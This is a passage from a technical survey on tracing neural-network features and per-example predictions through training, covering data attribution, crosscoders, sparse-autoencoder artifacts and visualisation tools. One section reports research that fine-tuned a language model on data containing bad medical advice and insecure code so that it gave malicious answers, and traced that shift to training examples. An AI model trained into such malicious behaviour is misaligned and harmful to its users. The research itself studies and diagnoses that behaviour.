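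Suppose the old car's loss goes from 0.44 to 0.50, 0.70 and 0.91, while a truck's goes from 0.9 to 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3. The changes are (0.06, 0.20, 0.21) and (−0.1, −0.3, −0.2), and their correlation is −0.83. Nagaraj and colleagues interpret a negative score as a conflict, in which learning one example makes the network worse at the other.

They tested the score by using it to choose small training sets. A network trained on the best-scoring 10% of CIFAR-100 reached 35.5% accuracy, about one percentage point more than with the next best selection method. On ImageNet, training on 30% of the images gave 61.1% accuracy, just behind the best method. Subsets chosen with a ResNet-18 also worked for other architectures, giving accuracy less than two points below that of subsets chosen with the architecture being trained.

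The score can find a useful set of examples, but it doesn't establish that training on a particular truck affected the loss on a particular car. The correlation is symmetric, so it doesn't show which example influenced the other. Both losses may also respond to something else, such as a cut in the learning rate or a batch full of other trucks. The score is best used to shortlist examples for checking with gradients and retraining.

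### Removing images behind a visual feature

Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) ran the most relevant retraining test on image networks, a small one described in *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*. They trained ResNet-18s on a tenth of ImageNet and used linear probes to detect two features in the hidden layers. One was "snakes", and the other was a transition from fine detail to a smooth area, such as fur against a plain background. They then used TRAK to rank the training images by their importance to each probe's predictions. For snakes, whole animals ranked highest in deeper layers, while snake-like textures ranked highest in an earlier one.

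Konz and colleagues removed the top 100, 1,000 or 10,000 images, retrained the networks and fitted new probes. Even with 10,000 images removed, about 8% of the training set, the probes detected both features as well as before. They conclude that the network learns such features from a broad range of examples instead of a few special ones.

The test may have been too lenient. The new probes were still trained on the original set of concept images, including any that the network was no longer trained on. A network that was never trained on images of a particular snake can still have enough general features for a probe to recognise it. The test set for the second feature had only 20 images. The probes covered only the end of training, so they couldn't show whether the features appeared later than before.

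Some studies refit only the probe, which tests even less. *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* (Nolting, Schild and colleagues, 2026) studied a vision transformer that tells individual gorillas apart. It found a direction for sex that separated males from females among gorillas the network had not trained on, with an AUC of up to 0.91. Young adult males, which are hard to tell from females by sight, contributed unusually heavily to the probe. But leaving out all the images of any one gorilla and refitting the probe barely changed its accuracy.

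The network's weights stayed the same throughout, so this shows only that the probe doesn't depend on any one gorilla. The feature itself could still depend on one. But the feature probably didn't come from the gorilla training, because Nolting and colleagues found that the network could separate the sexes about equally well before that training. Searching only the gorilla photographs would miss the images that first formed the feature.

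They also used heat maps to show which parts of the training and test images mattered. For females nursing an infant, the maps highlighted the infant as well as the mother's face and body, which suggests a shortcut. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025) similarly links a test prediction to specific regions of specific training images. For the old car, such a map could suggest whether a truck mattered because of its radiator or the road under it.

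### Text that builds an induction head

The most thorough retraining tests come from language models. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) traced attention heads, the parts of a transformer that copy information from earlier in a text, back to training examples. They studied mainly induction heads, which continue repeated patterns, but also previous-token heads, which attend to the token (a word or piece of a word) just before the current one. If "Ford Cortina" appears early in a text and "Ford" appears again later, an induction head raises the score for "Cortina".

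Their method has four steps:

1. Track a head's score during training and find the period in which it rises sharply. For induction heads, the score measures how much attention the head pays to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current one.
2. Choose a quantity $f$ that measures what the head does. For an induction head, this is how much it raises the logit of the correct next token in random sequences that repeat.
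3. Compute the influence of every text sample in that period on $f$, using only the head's own weights and EK-FAC for the inverse Hessian.
4. Train again with the highest-scoring samples removed or duplicated.

The researchers used four Pythia language models, with 14, 31, 70 and 160 million parameters. For the induction heads, they scored between 819,200 and 1,228,800 samples per model and selected about a tenth of them, usually 100,000. To remove a sample, they ignored its gradient and left everything else unchanged, including the random seed and data order.

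In all four models, removing the selected samples delayed or weakened both kinds of head, while duplicating them made the heads form sooner. Removing or duplicating the same number of random samples had little effect. In a stricter control for induction heads, Chen and colleagues added text that had the same repeated pairs and triples of tokens as the selected samples and was matched for subject area and unpredictability. This text was less effective than the selected samples, so simple repetition doesn't fully explain their effect.

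Repetition was still the most visible property of the top samples. They included long, nearly identical blocks of XML colour settings, mathematical text in LaTeX, database records that repeated the same fields, and apparent rubbish such as "AczgAczgAczg". To test whether the samples' patterns mattered more than their content, Chen and colleagues had another language model extract patterns from the top 2,000 samples for the smallest Pythia model and write programs that generated new text from them. They added this text shortly before the heads formed or while they were forming.

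| Pythia model | Synthetic samples added | Induction score without them | Induction score with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 100,000 | 0.432 | 0.485 |
| 31M | 20,000 | 0.472 | 0.523 |
| 70M | 20,000 | 0.304 | 0.352 |
| 160M | 10,000 | 0.508 | 0.558 |

Patterns from the 160M model's own top samples raised its score only to 0.521, so a small model can be a useful guide to a larger one.

The selected text affected how quickly the heads formed more than whether they formed. The scores eventually levelled off at similar values whether the text was removed or duplicated. Influential samples were spread evenly through the period instead of clustering just before the sharp rise. The induction score rose even when training ignored a random 95% of the samples. Chen and colleagues conclude that evidence for the head accumulates steadily across the data, and that repetitive text supplies it faster.

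This may reconcile their results with those of Konz and colleagues, who looked only at the finished network. A visual feature could also form later without its best examples and still be there at the end. The timing matters for the old car, because if the boxy feature formed a few epochs later, the switch to Truck could happen at a different time.

The removal tests also bear on in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier parts of a text to predict later ones. Chen and colleagues measured this by comparing the loss at the 500th token with the average loss over the first 50. In-context learning improved when they strengthened the induction heads and got worse when they weakened them. The experiment shows that the selected text affects both the heads and in-context learning. Chen and colleagues call this direct causal evidence that induction heads support in-context learning, which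 slightly overstates the result, because repetitive text could also improve in-context learning by another route. They acknowledge that hidden common causes remain possible.

The effect is also hard to confine to one head. In the smallest model, samples selected for one induction head also influenced the other induction heads, with scores about ten times higher than for most of the remaining heads. In the 160M model, some heads weakened (one by 0.26) while others took over, so a single head's score can be misleading.

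The method has two limits that matter for tracing a visual feature. It counts only a sample's direct effect on the head's own weights, not effects through earlier parts of the model. And when Chen and colleagues applied it to a few sparse-autoencoder features, they only inspected the top samples and didn't retrain. One feature's top samples were full of LaTeX, which seems plausible but doesn't show that LaTeX formed the feature.

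### Tracing a direction or a decision rule

*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) traces a direction in a layer's activations instead of a component such as a head. It sets $Q = v \cdot a(x)$ in the influence formula, which is the activation along the direction $v$ for a test input $x$. Of these methods, this one comes closest to tracing the boxy feature.

Their main test used Qwen2.5-7B, a language model, and a direction for "evil" answers. They fine-tuned the model on four datasets in which half the examples were harmless and half contained things like bad medical advice or insecure code. Removing the examples with the highest scores and retraining made the model's answers less malicious, as judged by another model. Training on only the top 10% to 20% could make them more malicious than training on the whole dataset. Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence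 functions on all four datasets.

They also tried a shortcut that ranks each training example $z$ by $v \cdot a(z)$, its own activation along the direction. Scoring 1,000 examples took 57 seconds instead of 1,170. The shortcut often worked well, but sometimes failed completely on a dataset of wrong answers to maths problems, which had little obvious connection to evil. It finds examples that already display a feature, which need not be the ones that build it. For the boxy feature, it would list the boxiest vehicles, including ones the network learned long ago that no longer change its weights.

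In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) fitted a weighted sum of 75 sparse-autoencoder features to predict how likely Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct is to refuse a request. They estimated how one training step on each of 200 request-and-answer pairs would change the weights in that sum. The method separates changes in the features' activations from changes in the tendency to refuse, much like the split between activation and weight in the old car example.

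One training pair often changed many features at once. Teaching the model to refuse a story about murdering a warthog strengthened the link between violent scenes and refusal, as expected. It also strengthened the link between requests about religious and ethnic groups and refusal, and weakened the link between questions about copyright and refusal.

Habibi and colleagues then removed pairs that mainly affected unintended features and fine-tuned the model again. Accuracy at refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones was 79.5% with all 200 pairs. It rose to 84.0% when people reviewed the choice of pairs, but only to 80.0% when selection was automatic. The model without any fine-tuning scored 85.0%, although it refused fewer of the harmful requests. They used one random seed and didn't test removing the same number of random pairs, so any smaller dataset might have helped. The weighted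 sum also approximated the model poorly. It predicted refusals correctly 69.6% of the time on a mixed set of requests, where always giving the more common answer would score 68.0%.

### What a retraining test can establish

An attribution score predicts what would happen if the training data changed, and we can check that prediction by retraining the model on the changed data. This check matters because reasonable scores can disagree. On three of their four datasets, Kowal and colleagues found correlations of only 0.37 to 0.45 between Concept Influence scores and those from ordinary influence functions.

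Retraining has its own confounds. Suppose a developer removes the 200 trucks with the highest scores for the boxy feature, and the old car stays in Auto. The network has seen fewer trucks, which may have lowered its Truck scores for every image. Removing 200 random trucks would test for this. The selected trucks may also share large wheels and a grey road, so removing them could weaken several features at once. The developer would have to split the car's score again and check that most of the difference came from the boxy feature. If removing the trucks doesn't affect the car at all, similar trucks still in the training set may have formed the feature instead.

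The developer also needs to match the feature between the original and retrained networks, and chance differences between runs make this harder. Chen and colleagues' method of removing samples helps because both runs can start from the same checkpoint and use the same batches. If the car moved to Truck between epochs 5 and 6, the developer could return to the epoch 5 checkpoint, ignore the gradients of the selected trucks for one epoch, and compare the result with runs that ignore the same number of randomly chosen trucks. Each run would take one epoch of training instead of a full retraining.

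## Following token losses and features in language models

A language model predicts the next token of a text from the tokens before it. This is a classification problem with many classes, 50,000 in some of the models below. Researchers usually record the loss on the token that came next. Several tokens are often reasonable, so recording only the most likely one, as they record Auto or Truck for a car, can miss changes in the model's predictions. After "the mechanic looked at the", a model might rank "engine" third throughout training while its probability rises from 1% to 20%. An example is one token in one context, and its history is the loss on that token at successive checkpoints.

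Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, collected a million such histories in each of five training runs. They used small models with 124 million parameters, saved 222 checkpoints per run, and tested them on text outside the training data. They express the loss in bits and call it surprisal.

A token predicted with probability 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits, and a blind guess among 50,000 tokens gives 15.6 bits. The researchers fit a smooth curve to each surprisal history and use it to measure when the model learned the token and how much it forgot. The age of acquisition is the point in training where the curve first falls halfway from chance to its lowest value. Forgettability is the sum of all the rises along the curve. If surprisal falls from 15.6 to 4, rises to 7 and ends at 3, the age of acquisition is the point where it first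 reaches 9.3, and forgettability is 3 bits.

The histories were quite repeatable, with average correlations between runs of 0.84 for age of acquisition and 0.79 for forgettability. In one text about an app-building tool called fastlane, the model has to predict "lane" after a later "fast". This token had a high forgettability score, and its history had similar peaks and dips in all five runs. The order in which the models learned may explain this. Their predictions first resembled the frequencies of single tokens, then those of pairs, then those of longer sequences. A model that has just learned what usually follows "fast" may give "lane" a lower probability until it learns to use the earlier mention of fastlane.

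### Forgetting when the model reads each text once

An image classifier trains on the same images in every epoch, but language models often make only about one pass over their training data. In a single pass, each example comes up only once, so researchers can't track it by checking it whenever it appears in a batch. They have to run saved checkpoints on a fixed set of texts instead.

A rise in loss means different things depending on whether the model trained on the text. If it did, its loss on the text probably dropped just afterwards, and a later rise may mean that its memory of the wording is fading. Meanwhile, the model is getting better at language in general, which lowers the loss and can hide the fading. If the model never trained on the text, a rise means that something it learned from other texts now works less well on this one. Chang and colleagues computed their forgettability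 scores on test texts that were not in the training data, although their models made about six passes over that data.

*Exploring Forgetting in Large Language Model Pre-Training* (2024) reports a finished GPT-2 XL model's perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) on its training texts, in the order it had read them. If the model had forgotten the early texts, perplexity should have been higher for them, but there was no clear trend. The researchers argue that perplexity may not detect the forgetting. As indirect evidence, they point to a model that reread some earlier text during training and had a lower average perplexity, 281 compared with 304. But rereading could also help a model that had forgotten nothing, so this result doesn't prove that forgetting occurred.

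### Splitting a token's loss by weight direction

Average loss usually falls smoothly, even though models seem to learn some abilities suddenly. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, argue that averaging hides many sudden improvements. Different tokens may improve at different times, and the sum of their sudden drops can look smooth. A single token may also need several abilities. In 457 + 268 = 725, the model gets the 2 right only if it can add 5 and 6 and also carry a 1 from 7 + 8.

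Their method, POLCA, splits the change in each token's loss according to the direction in which the weights moved:

1. At regular intervals during training, find the direction in weight space along which the training loss curves most sharply (the top eigenvector of the Hessian). Each new direction has to be at right angles to the earlier ones.
2. For each token $x$ and direction $b$, estimate how much the movement along $b$ between two neighbouring checkpoints changed the token's loss:

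$$\Delta L_b(x) \approx \bigl(b\cdot\nabla L(x;\theta_t)\bigr)\,\bigl(b\cdot(\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t)\bigr).$$

3. Add these changes up from the start of training, which gives each token one curve per direction.
4. Drop the directions along which the average loss rose. For each remaining direction, drop the tokens whose loss rose.
5. For each direction separately, group the tokens with similar curves.

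The first factor in the formula is how strongly the token's loss depends on movement along $b$, and the second is how far the weights moved in that direction. Kangaslahti and colleagues also add a small correction for curvature.

A token's loss curve can stay flat while movement along one direction lowers the loss and movement along another raises it by the same amount. In an invented model with two weights, the directions are $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $(0.8, -0.6)$, the token's gradient is $(-3, 1)$, and the weights change by $(0.02, 0.06)$. Movement along the first direction changes the loss by $-1.0 \times 0.06 = -0.06$, and movement along the second changes it by $-3.0 \times (-0.02) = +0.06$, so the total change is zero.

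Their first experiment used a transformer with 9 million weights that learned to add three-digit numbers. They followed 5,000 output digits along 50 directions. Grouping the digits by their ordinary loss curves largely separated them by position (ones, tens, hundreds, thousands), but not by whether the model had to carry. The table compares the groups with the highest proportion of carries and gives the share of groups with a hidden breakthrough, meaning a sharp bend in the curve after step 1,000, by which point the average loss had levelled off.

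| Curves used for grouping | Highest share of carries in a group | Groups with hidden breakthroughs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 51% | 0% |
| Loss split by individual weights | 79% | 2% |
| POLCA with random directions | 90% | 3% |
| POLCA | 97% | 36% |

The jump from 51% to 97% overstates the benefit of the chosen directions. Ordinary loss gives one set of groups, but POLCA gives a set for every direction, and the table reports the best group from any of them. Random directions had the same advantage and reached 90%, although their best group contained fewer of the carries. The chosen directions made a much bigger difference to the hidden breakthroughs. Kangaslahti and colleagues also tuned the grouping settings on this task, where they already knew which digits needed a carry.

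The second experiment used a 40-million-weight model trained on English Wikipedia for one epoch. Of 30 directions, 26 lowered the average loss, and 22 of those produced at least one group that simple grammatical labels could describe. One group consisted of "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Along another direction, the loss on noun phrases that rename something just mentioned moved in the opposite way to the loss on similar phrases in lists. Grouping by ordinary loss found only one fairly simple ability, finishing nouns that span several tokens. The English labels are less certain than the arithmetic ones because the researchers refined them by hand after looking at typical members of each group.

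The arithmetic model's weight space has 9 million dimensions, and a direction in it is a way of changing the model. A feature is instead a direction among the 512 activations at one point in the model, and how active it is depends on the input. At a single checkpoint, we can measure how active a plural-noun feature is for the word "octopi". For a weight direction, we can only measure how the loss on a token changed as the weights moved along it. Moving the weights along one direction can change many features in several layers, and many directions can contribute to a change in the same feature.

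The two can be connected, though, by replacing the loss in POLCA's formula with a feature's activation, as in data attribution. Kangaslahti and colleagues didn't do this, so their groups show which tokens improved together but not which features the model used to predict them.

### One dictionary with a direction for each checkpoint

To follow features through training, several studies use a crosscoder, the kind of sparse autoencoder that Masip and colleagues used for their image tasks. It reads the activations from all the chosen checkpoints at once. If $x_c$ is a layer's activations for a token at checkpoint $c$, then

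$$f = \text{ReLU}\Bigl(\sum_c W_{\text{enc}}^{c}\,x_c + b_{\text{enc}}\Bigr), \qquad \hat{x}_c = W_{\text{dec}}^{c}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}^{c}.$$

The list of feature activations $f$ is the same for every checkpoint, but each checkpoint has its own decoder. Feature $i$ therefore has a separate direction $d_i^c$ at each checkpoint. The training loss is

$$\sum_c \lVert x_c - \hat{x}_c\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_c \sum_i f_i\,\lVert d_i^{c}\rVert.$$

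The second term penalises long directions, so a feature's direction should shrink towards zero at checkpoints where the feature is not useful. The relative norm, a common measure of when a feature exists, compares these lengths between checkpoints. If a feature's direction has a length of 0.2 at the first checkpoint and 0.6 at the second, its relative norm is $0.6/(0.2+0.6) = 0.75$, so the feature belongs mostly to the second.

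This lets a crosscoder represent the wheel feature that moved from one neuron to another as one feature, with the direction $(0,1)$ at epoch 10 and $(1,0)$ at epoch 50. But because $f$ is shared, a feature has only one activation per token throughout training. If its direction doubles in length, its contribution doubles for every token. Suppose the network's response to modern bodywork stays the same for modern cars but fades for one old car. A crosscoder can't represent this as a change in one feature, so it has to use a mixture of several. We need a separate readout at each checkpoint to follow a feature's activation for one example.

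*Learning to Read Out* (2026) applies the same idea to a model's last layer of weights, which turns activations into a logit for every token. In Pythia-160M, one dictionary described these weights at both early and late checkpoints. An autoencoder trained only on the final weights failed on the early ones, and separate autoencoders for the 32 checkpoints needed far more active features. For the old car, the equivalent would be tracking how much each feature counts towards Auto or Truck, rather than how active it is.

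### Which features matter to a grammar task, and when

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, used crosscoders to study how models learn to make verbs agree with their subjects. They trained crosscoders with 16,384 features on a middle layer of each of three models with about a billion parameters (Pythia, OLMo and the multilingual BLOOM). They picked checkpoints where accuracy or the activations changed sharply. For Pythia, these came after 128 million, 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens of training.

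The task uses sentence openings with one right and one wrong continuation, such as "The octopi" followed by "have" or "has". For each opening, they compute

$$m(x) = \log p(\text{wrong} \mid x) - \log p(\text{correct} \mid x).$$

The two probabilities share a denominator, which cancels, so this is just the wrong token's logit minus the correct one's. With its sign reversed, it is the same kind of score as Auto minus Truck. A feature's indirect effect is the rise in $m$ when the feature is set to zero. If "have" leads "has" by 1.2 before the removal and by 0.5 after it, the effect is 0.7. To avoid removing thousands of features one at a time, Bayazit and colleagues estimate the effects from gradients at ten points between the full activation and zero. They then average over the sentences and compare checkpoints with a measure they call RelIE:

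$$\text{RelIE}_i^{c} = \frac{|\text{IE}_i^{c}|}{\sum_{c'} |\text{IE}_i^{c'}|}.$$

The table gives this share for four features in Pythia.

| What the feature responds to | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ending "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The piece "man" | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

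Pythia's accuracy rose from near chance to above 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens, then levelled off. After that, detectors for particular word pieces became less important and detectors for grammatical categories became more important, a change that the accuracy record doesn't show. In BLOOM, features shared by several languages replaced some that had first responded to one. By the end of training, English, French, Spanish and Portuguese shared more of their top features for number agreement. Hindi shared fewer, and most of those were for punctuation and brackets.

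As a check, Bayazit and colleagues removed the ten most important features one at a time and measured the actual effect at each checkpoint. RelIE ranked the features by when they mattered in nearly the same order as the removals did, with average rank correlations of 0.945 for Pythia and 0.952 for OLMo. The correlations for the relative norm were lower, at 0.787 and 0.843, presumably because it doesn't depend on the task.

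But RelIE ignores signs. A feature that helps by 0.4 at one checkpoint and hurts by 0.4 at the next gets the same score as one that helps by 0.4 at both. The crosscoder also described the late model less well than the early ones. Replacing the activations with the crosscoder's reconstructions raised Pythia's loss by 0.03, 0.16 and 0.54 nats at the three checkpoints in the table, so the dictionary lacked some of what the final model had learned. (A nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural.)

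Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, also used crosscoders and found that most features begin to form around a particular point in training, with more complex ones appearing later. They used attribution to connect these changes to task performance. They divide training into a statistical phase followed by a feature-learning phase, which fits Chang and colleagues' finding that token frequencies dominate early. Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025), in *The Birth of Knowledge*, used sparse autoencoders and also found clear thresholds, in both training time and model size, at which features for particular subjects appear.

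### Fifty features that persist

Stecher and colleagues, in *Features have life history. And we should care*, look for features that persist during training. They trained separate sparse autoencoders on four layers each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M at seven checkpoints (steps 0, 1,000, 10,000, 40,000, 80,000, 120,000 and 143,000). They matched features at neighbouring checkpoints one to one by their activations on the same 20,000 tokens, requiring a correlation of at least 0.5. A feature counts as persistent if its chain of matches is stable in at least four of the six checkpoints after step 0. The smaller model had 51 persistent features and the larger one had 49.

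Of these, 73% in the smaller model and 59% in the larger were already present at step 1,000, in the first 1% of training. The definition favours early features, since one that appeared after step 40,000 could not be stable at four checkpoints. But it doesn't require features to appear as early as step 1,000, so the definition alone doesn't explain the finding.

To measure how much the models depend on these features, Stecher and colleagues removed all of them at once from all four layers. They did the same with two control groups of about the same size. One contained features that didn't persist but were similarly broad, meaning they were active wherever many narrower features were. The other contained features with no narrower ones beneath them, matched to the persistent group by layer and by how often they were active. The table gives the rise in loss in nats, with 95% intervals.

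| Removed features | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent | 0.90 (0.51 to 1.26) | 0.52 (0.48 to 0.56) |
| Broad but not persistent | 0.57 (0.27 to 0.90) | 0.14 (0.12 to 0.17) |
| No narrower features beneath them | −0.01 (−0.17 to 0.12) | 0.24 (0.23 to 0.26) |

In the smaller model, the intervals for the first two groups overlap a good deal. The groups could still differ, but an interval for the difference itself would be better evidence. Stecher and colleagues also report that the persistent features matter about 91 times as much as the third group, but that ratio means little because its denominator can't be distinguished from zero.

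The larger model gives much better evidence that the persistent features matter more than either control group. But removing the third group, which was meant to show the effect of removing unimportant features, hurt the model's performance more than removing the broad features did. Being broad therefore doesn't reliably make a feature important, and the pattern from the smaller model only partly repeats.

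The intervals cover variation between passages of text, not between training runs of the model or the autoencoder. The paper is also inconsistent about how the researchers removed features. According to the methods section, they set the features to zero, but according to the results section, they replaced each feature with its average. These two interventions can have different effects on the model's performance.

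### Massive activations and the most important features

Results like these depend on the features with the largest effects being part of the model, but Delisle and Tan (2026) show in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that such features can be artifacts of how the autoencoder was trained. In the middle layers of many language models, a few activations are enormous for certain tokens. In the ten models Delisle and Tan tested, 70% to 99.9% of the variation in a middle layer's activations lay along a single direction.

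Many autoencoders now limit the number of active features directly, by keeping only the $k$ largest (TopK), instead of penalising their total activation. Such an autoencoder can reconstruct the dominant direction in many ways. To produce $(10, 0)$, it could use one feature with direction $(1, 0)$ and activation 10, or two features with directions $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $(0.6, -0.8)$, each with activation 8.33, whose second components cancel. Removing the first of these two features leaves about $(5, -6.7)$. The large error in the second component may do a lot of damage, which makes the removed feature look important. Another training run would divide the dominant direction differently.

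Delisle and Tan tested crosscoders on Pythia-1.4B, using activations from step 71,000 and the final checkpoint. They trained each crosscoder with three random seeds and ranked the features by how much the reconstruction depended on them. They counted a feature as recurring if another run had one with a similar direction (cosine similarity above 0.7).

| Crosscoder | Top 50 features that recur | All features that recur |
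|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.7% | 69.7% |
| Dominant direction removed first and restored afterwards | 93.0% | 66.4% |

The average feature was fairly reliable, but the top-ranked ones, which researchers are most likely to study, were almost all artifacts of a single run. Removing a random direction instead of the dominant one didn't help (1.3%).

This doesn't necessarily undermine *Crosscoding Through Time*. Its crosscoders penalise total activation, which in the example above is 16.7 for the two-feature solution and 10 for the single feature, so the penalty favours the single feature. Delisle and Tan found that in ordinary autoencoders with this kind of penalty, 95% to 100% of the top features recurred in every model. They don't report the same figure for crosscoders, and Bayazit and colleagues ranked features by a different measure, so the crosscoders in *Crosscoding Through Time* still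 need to be tested separately. Bayazit and colleagues trained each crosscoder with three seeds, so they could do this by matching the top features between runs.

The number of features that seem to exist at only one checkpoint depends heavily on how strong a penalty the researcher chooses. In crosscoders with the same form of penalty, a weak penalty made 13.4% of the features exclusive to step 71,000 and 0.6% exclusive to the final checkpoint. With a penalty ten times stronger, the shares were 0.10% and 0.02%. RelIE is less affected by this choice because it measures effects on a task rather than the lengths of directions.

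The persistent features need more caution, because Stecher and colleagues used TopK autoencoders on Pythia-160M. For that model, Delisle and Tan found that only 9% of the top 50 features recurred. Accidental features could persist even though each checkpoint had its own autoencoder, because the matching used activations rather than directions. Features that together reconstruct the dominant direction tend to be active on the same tokens, so they could match well even if their directions were unrelated. Repeating the removals without the dominant direction would show how much of the 0.90 nats remains.

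The correction also makes features more useful for changing a model's behaviour. Delisle and Tan picked five of the top 50 features in Pythia-1.4B and altered them to switch the model's preference between "is" and "are". This never worked with the ordinary ranking, but it worked 31.9% of the time once they left out features aligned with the dominant direction.

Image networks can have the same problem. In the vision transformer DINOv2, one direction accounts for 96% of the variation among image patches. Removing it improved the reconstruction slightly, but the share of all features that recurred between runs fell from 29% to 17%. The correction therefore may not make features more reliable there.

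### From features back to single tokens

Most of these studies follow either single tokens or features.

| Study | What it follows | Results for single examples |
|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues | Token losses | Yes, but without features |
| Kangaslahti and colleagues | Token losses, split by weight direction | Yes, but without features |
| Bayazit and colleagues | Features and their effects on grammar | Averaged over sentences |
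| Ge and colleagues | Features and their effects on tasks | Links to overall performance |
| Sawmya and colleagues | Features | No |
| *Learning to Read Out* | Features of the output weights | No, since it uses no text |
| Stecher and colleagues | Features and the cost of removing them | Averaged over text |

Bayazit and colleagues came closest to linking per-example histories to features, because their method estimates each feature's effect on each sentence before averaging. Keeping those estimates would show, for "The octopi", how much higher the model scored "have" than "has" at each checkpoint and which features increased that margin. The effects need not add up to the margin, since features interact in the later layers. If the model scored "has" higher at 1 billion tokens and "have" higher at 4 billion, the features whose effects on that sentence changed most would be the first to test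 by removal.

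## Showing both views in one tool

A layer with 512 channels produces 2.56 billion average activations when it is recorded at 100 checkpoints for each of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. Only a few may help explain why the network reclassified one old car as a Truck. Researchers have built interactive displays for searching this kind of data, but most concentrate on two of three things: single examples, features, and changes over time.

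### Examples and features at one moment

ActiVis, one of the tools that Hinterreiter and colleagues cited as a basis for a feature view, connects examples with features. Kahng and colleagues designed it for use after training has finished. The user clicks on a layer in a diagram of the network, then picks examples from a panel that separates correct predictions from wrong ones. A grid appears with a row for each example, a column for each neuron, and darker dots for stronger activations. A scatterplot beside it places examples with similar activations close together.

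A row can also show the average for a group of examples $G$. For neuron $n$, that is

$$\bar a_n(G) = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{i \in G} a_n(i).$$

Users can group examples by label, predicted class or almost any property of the input. In one scenario, a network that sorts questions by type misclassifies many questions about numbers as requests for descriptions. Many of these start with "What is", as in "What is the diameter of a golf ball?", so the user groups all questions that start this way. The group's row has no clear pattern, which suggests that the network hasn't learned to distinguish the different kinds of "What is" question.

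ActiVis's grid would suit the old cars well, although ActiVis doesn't compare checkpoints. A developer could put the cars that moved to Truck in one group and the cars that stayed in Auto in another, then show both groups before and after the move in only four rows. A neuron that changed in the first group but not in the second would be worth investigating.

DeepEyes works while the network is still training. It samples small patches from the training images and records how strongly each filter (the detector behind a channel) responds to them. To help users decide when a layer is ready to inspect, it turns a patch's activations into shares $p_j$ that add up to one and computes their perplexity, which here measures how many filters respond at once:

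$$\text{perplexity} = 2^{-\sum_j p_j \log_2 p_j}.$$

In a layer with 20 filters, the perplexity is 1 if only one filter responds and 20 if all of them respond equally. When the histogram of these values stops shifting, the layer has probably settled. The user can then open maps that show which patches activate which filters and which patches activate none.

Patches that activate almost no filters can reveal a missing feature. While retraining an object classifier to recognise picture styles, Pezzotti and colleagues found that patches from the style "Geometric Composition" hardly activated any filter in the fifth convolutional layer, because the original training images had not included such large areas of flat colour. A network without a feature for antique cars might show a similar gap. But DeepEyes doesn't record how the network classifies each image over time, and its maps describe the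 network only at the moment the user requests them.

### Class changes next to weight changes

In *DeepTracker*, Liu, Cui and colleagues (2018) show the histories of single images next to changes in the network. They trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Every 1,600 steps, they saved its weights and recorded which of 50,000 validation images it classified correctly. The tool has three linked views. The first has a coloured strip for each class, which expands into a row for each image. The second shows how much each filter's weights changed. The third shows which filters changed most when many images of a class switched between right and wrong.

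The tool finds those moments with two rules. One picks out images that switch after a long stable stretch, and the other picks out images that switch and then stay stable. Take a car with the trajectory Auto, Auto, Auto, Truck, Auto, Truck, Truck, Truck and a window of three readings. The first rule picks out the change after the third reading, and the second picks out the change after the fifth. The tool then counts how many images of the class meet a rule at the same time. For mushrooms, nearly all the images switched between the same two readings.

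This kind of display can suggest a convincing explanation that fails when tested. While the network was unusually good at recognising gongs, two filters changed sharply at two moments when many gong images switched. The experts using the tool suspected that these filters strongly affected the class, but disabling the filters did not change accuracy on gongs or overall.

Liu and colleagues attribute this to redundancy, since a ResNet can lose several whole layers without much effect. It may also be a coincidence that the filters changed at the same time as the gongs. In this analysis the tool picked out the 100 filters that changed most, so some probably matched particular classes by chance. Liu and colleagues also don't say which checkpoint they tested. If they used the final network, other filters may have taken over a role these two had earlier.

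A change in a filter's weights doesn't show which images activate the filter, but Liu and colleagues considered it impractical to save every filter's activations for every image. They could have saved only the 2,048 average activations from the last hidden layer for each of the 50,000 images. Over the 750 readings in 1.2 million training steps, that would have taken about 307 GB, compared with roughly 1 TB for the log they did save.

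As a next step, Liu and colleagues suggest using DeepTracker to find the critical moments, then applying feature visualisation to the important filters at those moments. This would come close to linking the two views. Two experts also asked to see which wrong class was predicted, because the tool records only whether a prediction was right and so can't distinguish a car misclassified as a Truck from one misclassified as a Ship.

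### Maps that move

Other tools turn training into an animation. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *DeepVisualInsight*, show each image as a dot on a background coloured by predicted class. For each epoch, the method works as follows:

1. Run the images through the network and save the 512 activations of the last hidden layer.
2. Train a small network, an autoencoder, to compress these into two coordinates and expand them back into 512 values.
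3. Expand every position on the map in the same way, and use the classifier's own last layer to decide which class it belongs to.
4. Colour the position accordingly, or leave it white if the top two classes are nearly tied.

Each epoch's autoencoder starts from the previous one, with a penalty for changing too much, so that the map doesn't jump around.

One animation shows how other images can change how the network classifies a single image. As the network learned to correctly classify images altered to fool it, a test image of a cat drifted into the dog region along with ten altered images of dogs. Accuracy on altered images rose from 51.3% to 68.8%, while accuracy on ordinary test images fell from 92.3% to 89.9%. Images of trucks could affect an image of an old car in a similar way, but only retraining without the neighbouring images would show whether they caused the move.

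The researchers also gave 10% of CIFAR-10's training images false labels. Correctly labelled images moved into the region of their class within a few epochs. The mislabelled ones stayed in their original regions much longer, and some moved to the region of the false label late in training.

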